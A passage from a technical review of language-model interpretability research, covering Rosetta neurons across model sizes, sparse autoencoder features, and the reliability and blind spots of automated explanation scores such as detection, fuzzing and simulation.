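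The share also rises more than the capacity model predicts. If GPT-5.4 returns a yes verdict whenever a neuron's isolation is above some fixed value, the formula above gives the same share of yes verdicts among Rosetta neurons at every size. Either real networks differ from the capacity model or matching becomes stricter as networks grow.

### Code, mathematics and a JavaScript neuron

If larger models have room to isolate less important concepts, their additional Rosetta neurons should respond to more specialised subjects. To test this, Dravid and colleagues recorded what kind of document each Rosetta neuron's top 20 examples came from in Pythia, then divided each category's share of these examples by its share of the corpus. Code makes up 12% of the corpus, so if 24% of the top examples were code, the ratio would be 2.

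As the models grew, the ratios for code and mathematics rose and those for general prose and conversation fell. Samples of 1,000 unmatched neurons showed no such shift, and the results for Qwen2.5 were similar. All the Pythia models were trained on the same data, so the larger ones hadn't seen more code.

The categories are crude, however. "Mathematics" is a single dataset, so a neuron that responds to that dataset's layout would count as a mathematics neuron. Mathematical papers count as scientific text. A neuron that responds mostly to code may also respond to many concepts within it rather than one.

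A more demanding test used one neuron in Pythia-6.9B that responds to JavaScript. The researchers considered the Rosetta neurons whose top examples in The Pile had been labelled as JavaScript by an AI model, and chose the one with the highest average activation on those examples. They then applied it to CodeSearchNet, a collection of functions in six programming languages that is about 6% JavaScript. They ranked the functions by the neuron's average activation and kept the highest-ranked ones until they had 16 million tokens, roughly the amount of JavaScript in the collection.

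The selection was almost entirely JavaScript, with an F1 of 0.98. An unmatched neuron that the researchers had chosen by the same rule scored 0.09, barely better than a random selection at 0.06. They also trained GPT-2 XL further on each selection and measured its perplexity on new JavaScript, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens it is choosing between:

| Training data | F1 | Perplexity |
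|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 6.73 |
| Random selection | 0.06 | 3.59 |
| Selected by the unmatched neuron | 0.09 | 3.23 |
| Selected by the Rosetta neuron | 0.98 | 3.02 |
| All the JavaScript | 1.00 | 3.01 |

The unmatched neuron helped more than expected from its F1, probably because it picked a lot of PHP and other code for websites, which resembles JavaScript. It seems selective for a broader concept than the label.

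This is good evidence that the Rosetta neuron is selective, because the researchers chose it on one corpus and tested it on another. But the experiment compared only two neurons, and their selection wasn't quite even, since the unmatched neuron had to come from the same layer as the Rosetta neuron. The test set also contained no ordinary prose and no TypeScript, a close relative of JavaScript. The experiment used only one model size, so it doesn't show whether such neurons become more selective in larger models. Running it on all six Pythia models would test that directly.

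### How much of the trend comes from matching

Matching neurons across networks by correlation tends to pick out selective ones. In the capacity model, two neurons dedicated to the same concept correlate more strongly when each network isolates that concept better. Real models show a similar link, even at a fixed size. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* found that universal neurons are usually inactive but occasionally very active, as one would expect of monosemantic neurons, while the activations of other neurons are close to normally distributed.

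So we should expect Rosetta neurons to be more selective than the rest. Selection can also help explain why the gap grows with model size. The share of neurons that match shrinks as models grow, and if the matched neurons are always the most selective ones, a smaller share will be more selective on average.

Suppose selectivity follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and only the most selective neurons match. The table shows what happens if the matched share falls from 10% to 2.1%:

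| | Average of matched neurons | Average of the others |
|---|---|---|
| Small model | 1.75 | −0.19 |
| Large model, same distribution | 2.40 | −0.05 |
| Large model, every neuron 0.3 lower | 2.10 | −0.35 |

In the second row, the matched neurons look more selective although the population hasn't changed. The others also look slightly more selective, because they now include neurons that would have matched before. This doesn't fit the results, in which the unmatched neurons became less selective in vision models and slightly less selective in Pythia. The third row does fit, because the average selectivity of the matched neurons rises and that of the others falls, even though every neuron in the model has become less selective by the same amount.

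This is an extreme case, because real matching doesn't just pick the most selective neurons. A neuron that responds to a broad mixture can have a counterpart in another model, and a selective neuron can lack one. The calculation therefore shows only that selection could explain the whole pattern.

The control with untrained networks doesn't settle this, because it measured only the number of matches. It couldn't have tested the trend in kurtosis either. An untrained network has random output weights, so nearly all its neurons would have kurtosis close to zero, regardless of which ones matched.

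A better control would compare neurons in small and large models that correlate equally strongly with their matches. If the neurons from the larger model were still more selective, stricter selection couldn't be the reason. Another control would select the same share of neurons at every model size, such as the 2% with the highest correlations. Both tests could reuse the correlations already computed for matching.

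Dravid and colleagues describe both kurtosis and GPT-5.4's verdicts as proxies for comparing populations as models grow, and say that they don't settle how to define monosemanticity in real models. That is reasonable, but relative trends also depend on a measure working the same way at every size, which is doubtful for kurtosis because of the effect of width.

### How opposite trends can hold at once

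Even if Rosetta neurons do become more selective, the average neuron may become less so. Here is an invented example, in which the number of matched neurons grows with an exponent of about 0.6:

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| All neurons | 40,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Matched neurons | 4,000 (10%) | 42,000 (2.1%) |
| Monosemantic among matched | 2,400 (60%) | 37,800 (90%) |
| Monosemantic among the others | 7,200 (20%) | 293,700 (15%) |
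| Monosemantic in total | 9,600 (24%) | 331,500 (17%) |

Among matched neurons, the rate of monosemanticity rises from 60% in the smaller model to 90% in the larger one, but across all neurons it falls from 24% to 17%. Almost half of this fall would have occurred even if the rates had stayed at 60% for matched neurons and 20% for unmatched ones, because matched neurons, which are more selective, make up a smaller share of the larger model.

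As with the Pythia studies, a researcher who searches for the best neuron for each concept would probably report an improvement, since the large model has about 35 times as many monosemantic neurons. A researcher who judges 100 random neurons from each model would expect to find 24 monosemantic neurons in the small model and 17 in the large one. That 7-point difference is within the margin of error of about 11 points, so this researcher would most likely report that size makes no difference.

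All four would be correct about the same two models. The polarization effect is therefore consistent with the falling monosemanticity that Wang and colleagues found in random Pythia neurons. It is also consistent with the lack of improvement that Zimmermann and colleagues found in vision models, where they scored units of every kind.

In this example, 89% of the large model's monosemantic neurons are unmatched, even though unmatched neurons are less likely to be monosemantic. This result depends on the invented 15% rate for unmatched neurons. If only 1% of them were monosemantic, most of the monosemantic neurons would be matched (Rosetta) neurons, and the overall rate would be under 3%. Raising the rate among matched neurons from 90% to 100% would add only 0.2 points to the overall rate. A good estimate of the large model's overall selectivity therefore depends mainly on measuring the unmatched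 neurons accurately.

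## Labelling and scoring millions of sparse autoencoder features

Most neurons in a large model have no counterpart in other models, and many respond to several unrelated things. Many researchers therefore now explain and score the units of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) instead. An SAE often has many times as many units as there are neurons in the layer it is trained on, so researchers needed more efficient ways to score them.

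### From neurons to features

Suppose a layer has two neurons. French text gives them activations of (1, 1), chemical formulas give (1, 0) and chess terms give (0, 1). The first neuron responds to French and chemistry and the second to French and chess, so both are polysemantic. But each concept has its own direction, so a method that looks for directions could separate all three.

An SAE rewrites a list of d activations, h, as a weighted sum of F directions, where F is usually much larger than d:

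z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each entry of z is the activation of one SAE feature, and the matching column of W_dec is that feature's direction. The function σ sets most entries to zero. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, write the quantity that training minimises as

‖h − ĥ‖² + α × L(z).

The squared distance is the reconstruction error, L(z) penalizes using too many features or using them too strongly, and α sets the balance between the two terms.

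Accurate reconstruction isn't enough by itself. In the two-neuron example, an SAE could rebuild the French activations exactly with either a single French feature or the sum of the chemistry and chess features. The penalty favours the single feature. A common variant, the TopK SAE, needs no penalty because it keeps only the k largest entries of z and sets the rest to zero. Neither version rewards features for being understandable. Researchers hope that the sparsest description of the activations is also one that people can understand, but they have to test this.

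Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 neurons per layer, while SAEs for the same model have about 262,000 features per layer, or 18 times as many. One set of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 9B has about 131,000 features for each of the model's 42 layers, or 5.5 million in total. Researchers can add more by training SAEs at several points within a layer and in several sizes. By 2024 they had trained SAEs on models as large as OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet.

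*DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that studies usually inspect by hand around a hundred of the 16,384 to 262,144 features in a typical SAE. Automatic scoring covers more features, but often still only a sample. For example, *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) scored 1,000 features for each of three SAE designs.

### Detection and fuzzing

Simulation scoring, in which an AI model predicts a feature's activation on every token, takes too much compute to use on millions of features. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo and colleagues replaced it with simpler yes-or-no tests. They reason that an SAE feature is inactive on nearly all text, so most of the variation in its activation comes from whether it is active at all.

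In detection, a scorer model reads the explanation and several short texts, and decides which ones activate the feature. In fuzzing, certain tokens in each text are marked, and the scorer decides whether all the marked tokens fit the explanation. Suppose the explanation is "positions in American football" and a text about offensive line coaches has "about" and "men" marked. The scorer should answer no, even though the text is on the right subject.

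Paulo and colleagues ran their models on 10 million tokens of RedPajama-v2, a collection of web text. Llama-3.1-70B wrote each explanation from 40 excerpts of 32 tokens. To compare methods, the researchers scored just over 500 features, each on 100 excerpts that activated it and 100 that didn't. The activating excerpts came in equal numbers from each tenth of the feature's activation range, so the score covers weak activations as well as strong ones, unlike scores based mostly on top-activating examples.

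The estimated costs below are for scoring 100,000 features on 100 excerpts each:

| Method | Llama 70B as scorer | Claude 3.5 Sonnet as scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | $588 | $5,500 |
| Fuzzing | $676 | $6,200 |
| Simulation, all tokens at once | $3,600 | $31,500 |
| Simulation, token by token | $18,700 | $219,100 |

At these prices, detection with Llama would cost about $32,000 for all 5.5 million Gemma features, while token-by-token simulation with Claude would cost about $12 million. The paper puts the cost of writing the explanations at $200 per million features, which is probably too low. At the price per token implied by the table, that would buy fewer than 600 tokens per feature, and the 40 excerpts alone take up 1,280 tokens. Even at several times $200 per million features, explaining would cost less than scoring.

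Fuzzing agrees with simulation fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.75 across 800 explanations, compared with 0.44 between detection and simulation. This makes sense because fuzzing and simulation both depend on which tokens are active, whereas detection depends only on the text as a whole. Fuzzing and simulation can still disagree sharply about a single feature. An explanation about web addresses that contain search terms scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. The scorer could easily distinguish marked addresses from other marked text, but the simulator couldn't predict which part of an address would activate the feature.

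People also rated 81 of the explanations. Their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing, 0.60 with simulation and 0.59 with detection. This is too few explanations to establish which score is best, but fuzzing and detection seem to match human judgement about as well as simulation, which takes more compute. However, the marked tokens in fuzzing can reveal the answer without the explanation.

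The choice of excerpts shown to the explainer also affects the scores. On average, explanations based on excerpts from the whole activation range scored higher than those based on only the top examples. For one feature, explanations from the top examples described buffers, meaning things that separate or protect. An explanation from the whole range also covered "buff" and "Buffy", and it scored 0.93 on detection, compared with 0.74. For another feature, the top examples worked better. They led to an explanation about food and leftovers that scored 0.89 on detection, while the whole range produced a vague description of prepositions and articles that scored 0.54.

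### What random networks can score

The typical explanation is far from perfect, but clearly better than chance:

| | Median fuzzing score | Median detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Random explanation | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| SAE with random weights | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Trained SAE | 0.76 | 0.74 |

*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports nearly the same medians for its own SAEs, 0.76 for fuzzing and 0.75 for detection. At a detection score of 0.74, the scorer is wrong on about one text in four, and a quarter of the features scored below 0.63. The advantage of SAE features over neurons remained even when Paulo and colleagues counted only the most active neurons on each token.

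The random SAE in the table was applied to a trained language model. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran the reverse control in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on transformers with random parameters and compared them with SAEs trained on ordinary Pythia models, using a wide range of model sizes and several ways of randomising the parameters. In many settings, the two groups of SAEs had similar explanation scores and reconstruction quality.

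Training the SAE raises the scores a lot, but training the language model often barely changes them. This is probably because different words still produce different activations in a transformer with random weights. An SAE can then find a direction for the word "king", and the explanation "the word 'king'" will be accurate and score well even though the model has learned nothing about kings.

These scores may be accurate, since the "king" feature is selective, just as some cells in randomly wired networks do prefer one category. But a high score can't show that the language model learned the concept or uses it. Heap and colleagues conclude that the usual scores are useful but insufficient, and recommend that researchers routinely include random baselines and measure how abstract the features are. A feature that responds to one word in any context would then rank below one that responds to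 an idea expressed in many different words.

SAEs with good reconstruction and sparsity can still miss most of the true features, a finding that van der Ben and colleagues cite from *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026).

### Features that change with the random seed

If SAE features are real parts of a model, training another SAE on the same activations should find them again. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and k set to 64, changing only the random seed. They counted a feature as reappearing in another SAE if that SAE had a feature whose direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the original. Unrelated directions in a model of this width typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.04, so such a match is very unlikely to be due to chance.

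On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs, but most features reappeared in nearly every SAE and a smaller group reappeared in almost none. The researchers called a feature stable if it reappeared at least 95% of the time and unstable if it reappeared at most 5% of the time.

Stable features had higher detection scores than unstable ones, and 4.5 times as many of them had perfect scores. The two groups also had different kinds of explanation. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of explanations for unstable features but 11.3% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1% for unstable features and 32.0% for stable ones. GPT-5 could classify features as stable or unstable with 88% accuracy using only their explanations.

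Removing stable features also did much more damage to reconstruction and to GPT-2's next-token predictions than removing unstable ones, even though Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable features for every stable one. They did this to make the comparison fair, because unstable features are active on fewer tokens (0.18%, compared with 0.44% for stable ones).

This is probably the best available answer to the results from random transformers. A random transformer makes no useful predictions, so removing its features couldn't make the predictions much worse, however well their explanations scored. The experiment gives some evidence that stable features in a trained model carry information the model uses, but it doesn't validate each explanation, because it removed features in large groups. For a different kind of evidence, Paulo and colleagues changed features while the model was writing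 and tested whether an explanation became more predictable from the resulting text. Features of a trained SAE did better on this test than those of an SAE with random weights.

Unstable features aren't simply noise. Directions that belong to unstable features in one SAE lie mostly in the same smaller part of the activation space as those in another SAE, even though the individual directions differ. Imagine a region with four dimensions. One SAE might place its four features along the axes, and another might use these four directions instead:

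½(1, 1, 1, 1), ½(1, 1, −1, −1), ½(1, −1, 1, −1), ½(1, −1, −1, 1)

Every direction in this set has a cosine of 0.5 or −0.5 with every axis, so no feature would count as reappearing, even though both sets span the same space. If training doesn't strongly favor either set, the random seed may determine which one is learned, and it would be a mistake to treat any one of those directions as the model's own unit.

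Gerasimov and colleagues also collected features from several SAEs, kept those most likely to reappear, and briefly trained a new SAE that started from them. The new SAE reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary one. A researcher who can train several SAEs can therefore avoid many unstable features. But most studies score features from a single SAE, and a detection score doesn't measure whether a feature would reappear with another seed.

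### How much one feature's score varies

Scores can also change when the SAE stays the same. Van der Ben and colleagues took about 250 active features from an SAE for Pythia-160M and a similar number from one for Apertus-8B, a Swiss multilingual model. They varied one choice at a time: the corpus, the draw of examples, the explainer or the wording of the explanation. To vary the draw, they made five random selections of ten excerpts from each feature's top 100.

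They measured reliability with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC):

ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

It is 1 if every feature keeps the same score in all conditions, and around 0 if a score says nothing about how the same feature would do in another condition. In the table, each cell gives Pythia's value and then Apertus's:

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
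|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 |
| Draw of examples | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 |
| Wording | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 |

Detection and simulation scores depend heavily on the corpus and on which examples are drawn from it, but hardly on wording. For one feature, five draws led to nearly identical explanations, yet the simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. Checking whether explanations agree therefore won't reveal this variation in scores.

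The ranking of features also changed between draws. For simulation and detection, the top-ten lists from different draws overlapped about as little as lists picked at random, which would share less than half a feature on average with about 240 features to choose from. A researcher who picks the ten best-scoring features to study could get an almost entirely different ten from another draw.

Differences between SAE designs were small by comparison. For detection, the corpus accounted for 60% of the measured variation in Pythia and 46% in Apertus, draws for 20% and 17%, and SAE design for 1% and 15%. The percentages in the paper's main text differ slightly from those in its appendix. The best design also depended on which score was used.

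Some of the unreliability comes from the small size of the tests. Van der Ben and colleagues based each detection score on about ten activating excerpts and ten others. If a scorer's true accuracy is 0.75, a test with 20 excerpts has a margin of error of about 19 points, compared with 6 points for the 200 excerpts that Paulo and colleagues used. Within a draw, the scores of Pythia's features had a standard deviation of only 5 or 6 points, so chance could easily change their ranking.

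Averaging would help. If the ICC of one draw is r and the errors in different draws are independent, the reliability of an average over n draws is

nr / (1 + (n − 1)r).

For detection, reaching a reliability of 0.75 would take about 14 draws in Pythia and 40 in Apertus. If all the variation came from the number of excerpts, a test ten times as long would raise the reliability of a single score from 0.18 to about 0.68 in Pythia and from 0.07 to about 0.43 in Apertus. The reliability in Apertus would still be too low to trust a ranking.

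The simulation results are harder to interpret. Pythia's average simulation score was 0.52 in one draw and −0.12 in another. With 239 features, the standard error of each average is about 0.02, so chance variation between features can't explain the gap. Something must have affected nearly all the features in a draw at once. The scoring prompt also specifies one number per text, although the paper describes the score as working token by token. These results are therefore weak evidence about the simulation score that OpenAI used for GPT-2 XL.

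The fuzzing results need similar caution. Fuzzing scores averaged around 0.55, barely above guessing, whereas the median in Paulo and colleagues' study was 0.76. A test that hardly works for any feature can't rank features reliably. The low ICC values show that this version of fuzzing was unreliable. The method may well do better with other SAEs and scorers.

An average over many features is much more stable than one feature's score if the errors are independent. This explains why Paulo and colleagues found almost the same median detection score on RedPajama-v2 and The Pile, 0.74 and 0.76, even though the ranking of individual features may have changed. Comparing two SAE designs on the same text with the same models is therefore still possible, though the differences may be too small to matter. In *Size Doesn't Matter*, three designs scored 19.2%, 20.1% and 21.3%. If those are shares of features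 that passed, the margin of error on the difference between two designs is about 3.5 points even with 1,000 features per design. Comparing scores from separate papers is riskier because the corpus, sample and models usually differ.

The corpus also determines which features receive a score, because a feature that is never active in it has no activations to explain. Of the Pythia features that van der Ben and colleagues sampled, 258 were active in their sample of The Pile but only 215 in Wikipedia. Paulo and colleagues found that 15% of features in the larger Gemma SAEs, about 20,000 per layer, were never active in 10 million tokens of RedPajama-v2, compared with 1% in The Pile. An average score therefore covers only the features that were active in the chosen corpus.

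Choosing a score is also a problem for vision models. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) adapted simulation scoring to images and compared it with several standard measures of SAE quality. These measures didn't correlate with the new score or with one another.

### How explanations fail

A low score doesn't show whether the problem is the feature or its explanation. Kim and colleagues separate the two in a system for inspecting SAEs. If a feature responds to examples with no common pattern, no explanation could work. A better explanation would help only if the explainer missed a clear pattern, such as a shared word ending or the tone of the surrounding text.

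A feature can also score well when its explanation is too broad. Kim and colleagues describe two features that each respond to an arbitrary half of the terms in mathematics. Both look monosemantic, and "mathematical terms" seems to explain both. Simulation scoring and detection seldom expose the problem, because random text rarely contains the other half of the terms. Researchers who count monosemantic features would count this one concept twice, so an SAE with more features could seem more selective without separating any more concepts.

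To find such cases, the system compares explanations from three AI models and three scores. A person labels a few features, and a classifier extends those labels to the rest. Agreement among the models is helpful but not conclusive, since they may all miss the same pattern.

### Features that miss their own concept

A feature can respond only to its concept and still miss many examples of it. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, tested this in TopK SAEs for GPT-2. They reworded texts that activated a feature, without changing the meaning, and measured how often the feature was still active, which they call its sensitivity.

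They trained SAEs with three dictionary sizes and three values of k, using three seeds for each combination. For rare features, average sensitivity fell from 0.645 at k = 32 to 0.591 at k = 64 and 0.497 at k = 128. Dictionary size changed sensitivity by only about 2 points. Reconstruction improved as k rose, so a researcher who chose k by reconstruction alone would have picked the SAE whose rare features were least sensitive.

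Features drop out more often when more of them are allowed to be active, because a larger k can put the cutoff between features with nearly equal scores. Suppose the encoder gives five features scores of 9, 6, 1.03, 1.02 and 1.01. If k is 2, the weakest selected feature scores far above the next one, and a small change in wording won't affect the selection. If k is 3, the feature with 1.03 is selected by a margin of only 0.01, so a small change could cause another feature to replace it. In the largest SAE, 54% of examples had a margin below 0.01 when k was 128. Active features nearest the cutoff dropped out 94.1% of the time after rewording, and those furthest from it only 0.6% of the time.

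Some of these losses are legitimate. A feature that responds to the word "begin" should stop when a paraphrase uses "start". But that would apply at every value of k, so it doesn't readily explain the decline. Huang and colleagues' rare features were active on 0.5% to 5% of their data, while most features in the larger Gemma SAEs are active on less than 0.1%. They excluded even rarer features because there were too few examples, so the experiment didn't measure how often those drop out. Changing the training objective to reward features for staying ahead of their nearest competitors after rewording raised the sensitivity of rare features by 8.8 points on new texts.

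Neither top-activating examples nor random inactive texts can reliably reveal these misses. A better test is to write new texts for each explanation.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, built an AI agent that tests an explanation of a feature by writing some prompts that should activate the feature and closely related prompts that shouldn't. It then revises the explanation if the results don't fit. On 100 features from Gemma-2-2B, the final explanations had a combined score of 91.4% for covering the right prompts and excluding the wrong ones. This is encouraging for SAE features, although the agent had up to ten rounds to improve its explanations using feedback from the same kind of test.

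The agent also examines what a feature makes the model more likely to write. A feature may respond to words about cats but promote words such as "cute" and "lovely". Among features with reliable descriptions of both what they respond to and what they promote, the two differed in meaning in 70.7% of cases.

This more thorough check uses about 758,000 tokens per feature, 45 times as many as a detection score. Applying it to the 5.5 million Gemma features would take about 4 trillion tokens, so for now it is practical only for features that a researcher already has a reason to study.

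## Explanation scores that can be reached without reading the explanation

Most SAE features will only ever get a detection, fuzzing or simulation score, and researchers take a high score as a sign that the explanation is good. That makes sense only if a scorer needs the explanation to do well. Xupeng Chen tested this in the 2026 preprint *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, using simple rules based only on how the test items are laid out, ignoring both the explanation and the text. On several public datasets, these rules beat the AI scorers.

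### Clues in the layout

Much of the data comes from Neuronpedia, a public website that stores explanations of SAE features and the tests used to score them. Chen took 500 random features from one layer of GPT-2 Small and 1,001 stored fuzzing runs, nearly all by Gemini 2.0 Flash or Llama-3.1-70B. In fuzzing, the scorer decides whether the marked tokens in a text fit the explanation. Each feature has 20 texts that activate it and five that don't.

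The activating texts are 17-token windows cut around the feature's strongest activation. In 91.3% of them, the peak is on the ninth token, the middle one. That token is nearly always marked in activating windows and almost never in inactive ones. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the AI scorers. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of activating items and the share of inactive items that a scorer gets right, so guessing gives 0.5.

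The number of marks also shows whether a window is activating. In an activating window, the software marks every token whose activation is at least 30% of the window's maximum. In an inactive window, it marks as many tokens as are active at all in the average activating window. This number is larger because it includes weakly active tokens. Inactive windows had 3.6 marks on average and activating windows had 1.9, and a rule that used only the number of marks scored 0.969.

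Removing one clue from a test can leave another. Neuronpedia's newer runs for Google's Gemma-2-2B use 127-token windows in which the peak can be anywhere, and the middle-token rule fell to 0.552 on them. The counting rule still reached 0.981, compared with 0.794 for the AI scorers, though this comparison comes from only 27 runs on 12 features. EleutherAI's current scoring software no longer centres its windows by default, but it puts a mark at the same position in every inactive window. A rule that answers "yes" when that position has no mark reached 0.978. The software also showed the explainer 10 of each feature's 50 test examples, so those tests weren't entirely on new text.

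Simulation scores have the same problem. Suppose that in 20 of 25 windows only the middle token is active, always at the same strength, and that in the other five no token is active. A simulator that predicts activity only on the middle token of every window gets a correlation of 0.89 without using the text or the explanation. The same prediction scored 0.732 on the stored windows, where peaks differ in height and neighbouring tokens are often active too.

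The third clue is the order of the excerpts. OpenAI's published data on GPT-2 XL list each neuron's five top-activating excerpts before the random ones. For 400 of these neurons, Chen predicted an activation of 1 on every token of the first five excerpts and 0 on the rest. This scored 0.227 on average, while GPT-4's simulations scored 0.160. GPT-4 didn't have access to the order, so it can't have used this rule, and Chen thought of the rule only after examining the data. The rule does show how much a simulator can score by distinguishing the top excerpts from the random ones, without identifying which tokens matter.

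### Splitting a correlation in two

A simulation score pools the tokens of all the excerpts, so it rewards two different skills. Here is an invented example with two excerpts of four tokens each:

| | Excerpt 1 | Excerpt 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real activations | 0, 0, 8, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | – |
| Simulator A | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.38 |
| Simulator B | 0, 4, 4, 0 | 0, 4, 4, 0 | 0.38 |

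Simulator A identifies which excerpt activates the neuron but provides no information about the tokens. It gets the same score as Simulator B, which narrows the activity down to two positions but does not distinguish between the excerpts.

The preprint separates the two skills with a standard identity:

r = r_w √(1 − η²) √(1 − η̂²) + r_b η η̂

Here η² is the share of the variance in the real activations due to differences between excerpt averages, and η̂² is the same share for the simulated activations. r_b is the correlation between the real and simulated excerpt averages, and r_w is the correlation that remains after subtracting each excerpt's average from its tokens' activations. In the example, η² is 1/7, so η is 0.38. Simulator A has r_b = 1 and η̂ = 1, so its whole score comes from the second term. Simulator B has η̂ = 0 and r_w = 0.41, so its whole score comes from the first.

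A prediction that is constant within each excerpt can't score above η. Across the 400 neurons, η averaged 0.288, well above GPT-4's pooled score of 0.160. That score therefore can't show that GPT-4 could predict which tokens activate a neuron. GPT-4's average r_w, which does measure this, was 0.143.

The between-excerpt part of a score can still depend on the explanation. For example, a simulator given the explanation "chess terms" can use it to predict more activity in an excerpt about chess. One can test how much a score depends on the explanation by giving the scorer another unit's explanation. Chen did this with Jev, a commercial model that assigns probabilities to a fixed list of answers and generates no text. Jev scored 0.197 on OpenAI's neurons with GPT-4's explanations, but only 0.017 when the explanations were shuffled. Nearly all of its score therefore depended on the explanations,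 even though about three quarters of its lead over GPT-4 came from telling excerpts apart.

### Whether the scorers used the clues

The clues existed, but there is only weak evidence that any AI scorer noticed them. The size of the first gap is also uncertain. Neuronpedia doesn't store which tokens had marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the software, guessing which version had produced the runs. If the software had instead placed the marks in inactive windows at random, the middle-token rule would have averaged 0.880 and beaten the AI scorer in 523 of the 1,001 runs, which could easily happen by chance. The counting rule's 0.969 is more certain because it doesn't depend on where the marks are in inactive windows.

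The best direct evidence on whether AI scorers follow the middle-token rule comes from items where the rule gives the wrong answer. The first 50 features on Neuronpedia provided only 16 such items for each of three AI scorers. In 11 of them, the window activated the feature but its middle token had no mark, and each scorer correctly accepted 9 or 10 of these. The scorers also correctly rejected all five inactive windows with a mark in the middle. They don't seem to have followed the rule, although 16 items are too few to be sure. Their accuracy tended to be higher for features where the counting rule worked well, with a rank correlation of about 0.3. The scorers may have used the number of marks, or some features may be easier to score by any method.

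To test whether the clues change which features look best, Chen had Jev score 49 features on Neuronpedia's windows and on ordinary text. The two rankings correlated at 0.73. Scores on Neuronpedia's windows correlated less with the middle-token prediction (0.51), so by the criterion Chen had set in advance, there was no evidence that the clues reorder features. But the test isn't very sensitive, since on artificial rankings that mixed the two influences, it didn't detect a problem until the clues had a weight of 0.6.

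A scorer trained on such data is a greater worry. A small model trained on Neuronpedia's windows to predict which tokens are active scored 0.526 on new features, and the same model trained without explanations scored 0.438. The model without explanations could still read the text, so its score may not be due entirely to position, but the explanations evidently added little. On ordinary text, the model trained with explanations scored only 0.193. Choi and colleagues' fine-tuned simulator was trained on different data and may not have this weakness, but the same control would be worth running on it.

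This is a single-author preprint, and some of its results depend on Jev, whose design and training data are secret. OpenAI's neuron data have been public since 2023, so Jev may have been trained on them. Two open models of the same type scored close to zero on those neurons. The author reports no affiliation with or funding from Jev's maker. The results for the simple rules don't involve Jev.

### Tests without the clues

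The remedy for the position clue is to cut windows at random. For each of the 49 features, Chen took ordinary web text and cut 64-token windows around five activations, with the peak at a random position, then added five windows chosen at random. The middle-token prediction now scored 0.003, and the best single position, picked afterwards, scored 0.015. With these windows, real explanations clearly helped:

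| Simulator | Real explanation | Shuffled explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.331 | 0.013 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.194 | 0.019 |

Of Jev's score of 0.331, 0.285 came from within windows. The result for Llama matters more because Llama is an open model, so others can repeat it. But that result is less impressive than it looks, because a prediction that used each feature's best position, chosen from the real activations, averaged 0.171, and Llama beat it for only 25 of the 49 features.

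An earlier attempt to remove the positional clue joined four Neuronpedia windows into one passage, but the peaks still fell in the middle of each window. A prediction of activity at those four places scored 0.496, slightly above Jev's 0.476.

Marks need a different solution. If a rule uses only the marks, its balanced accuracy can't exceed

½ (1 + TV),

where TV is the total variation distance between the marks in activating and inactive windows. It is 0 if both kinds of window have the same distribution of marks and 1 if no pattern of marks occurs in both. If 90% of activating windows and 10% of inactive ones have a mark in the middle, TV for that clue is 0.8 and the limit is 0.9. Copying the marks for each inactive window from a random activating window would make TV zero, and rules based on marks would do no better than guessing. Chen derived this method but did not build a test with it.

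The preprint recommends publishing the score of the best rule of this kind next to every explanation score. Colin and colleagues' baseline for the two-image task served the same purpose, since it measured how often people could pick the right image without learning what activates the unit.

Even a test that passes these controls can't show that an SAE has learned anything about the model. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* fixed important parts of SAEs at random values and found that explanations of their features scored about as well as those for fully trained SAEs. Some of the features matched abstract concepts. The SAE with entirely random weights scored close to chance in Paulo and colleagues' study, so training only some parts seems to be enough to produce features that are easy to explain.

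### Scores that miss wrong explanations

A scorer can read a bad explanation carefully and still give it a high score if the formula hardly penalises the explanation's mistakes. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, checked 18 formulas for this problem. They started with correct labels showing which inputs contain a neuron's concept, then damaged them in two ways, each of which should lower a useful score. They either removed half the positive labels at random, as if the explanation were too narrow, or added random positive labels until there were twice as many, as if it were too broad.

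Only five formulas passed both tests: ordinary correlation, cosine similarity, F1, the intersection over union of active and labelled inputs, and the area under the precision–recall curve. Correlation on a mix of top-activating and random inputs, which OpenAI used, failed one test because it often did not fall when the labels became too broad. Balanced accuracy failed the same test, as did the share of top-activating inputs that fit the explanation, which never fell.

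The failures are easy to reproduce by hand. Take a neuron that is active on one token in 1,000, always and only when its concept is present, and an explanation that also covers another one in 1,000:

| Score | Correct explanation | Explanation twice as broad |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 1 | 0.9995 |
| Correlation | 1 | 0.71 |
| F1 | 1 | 0.67 |

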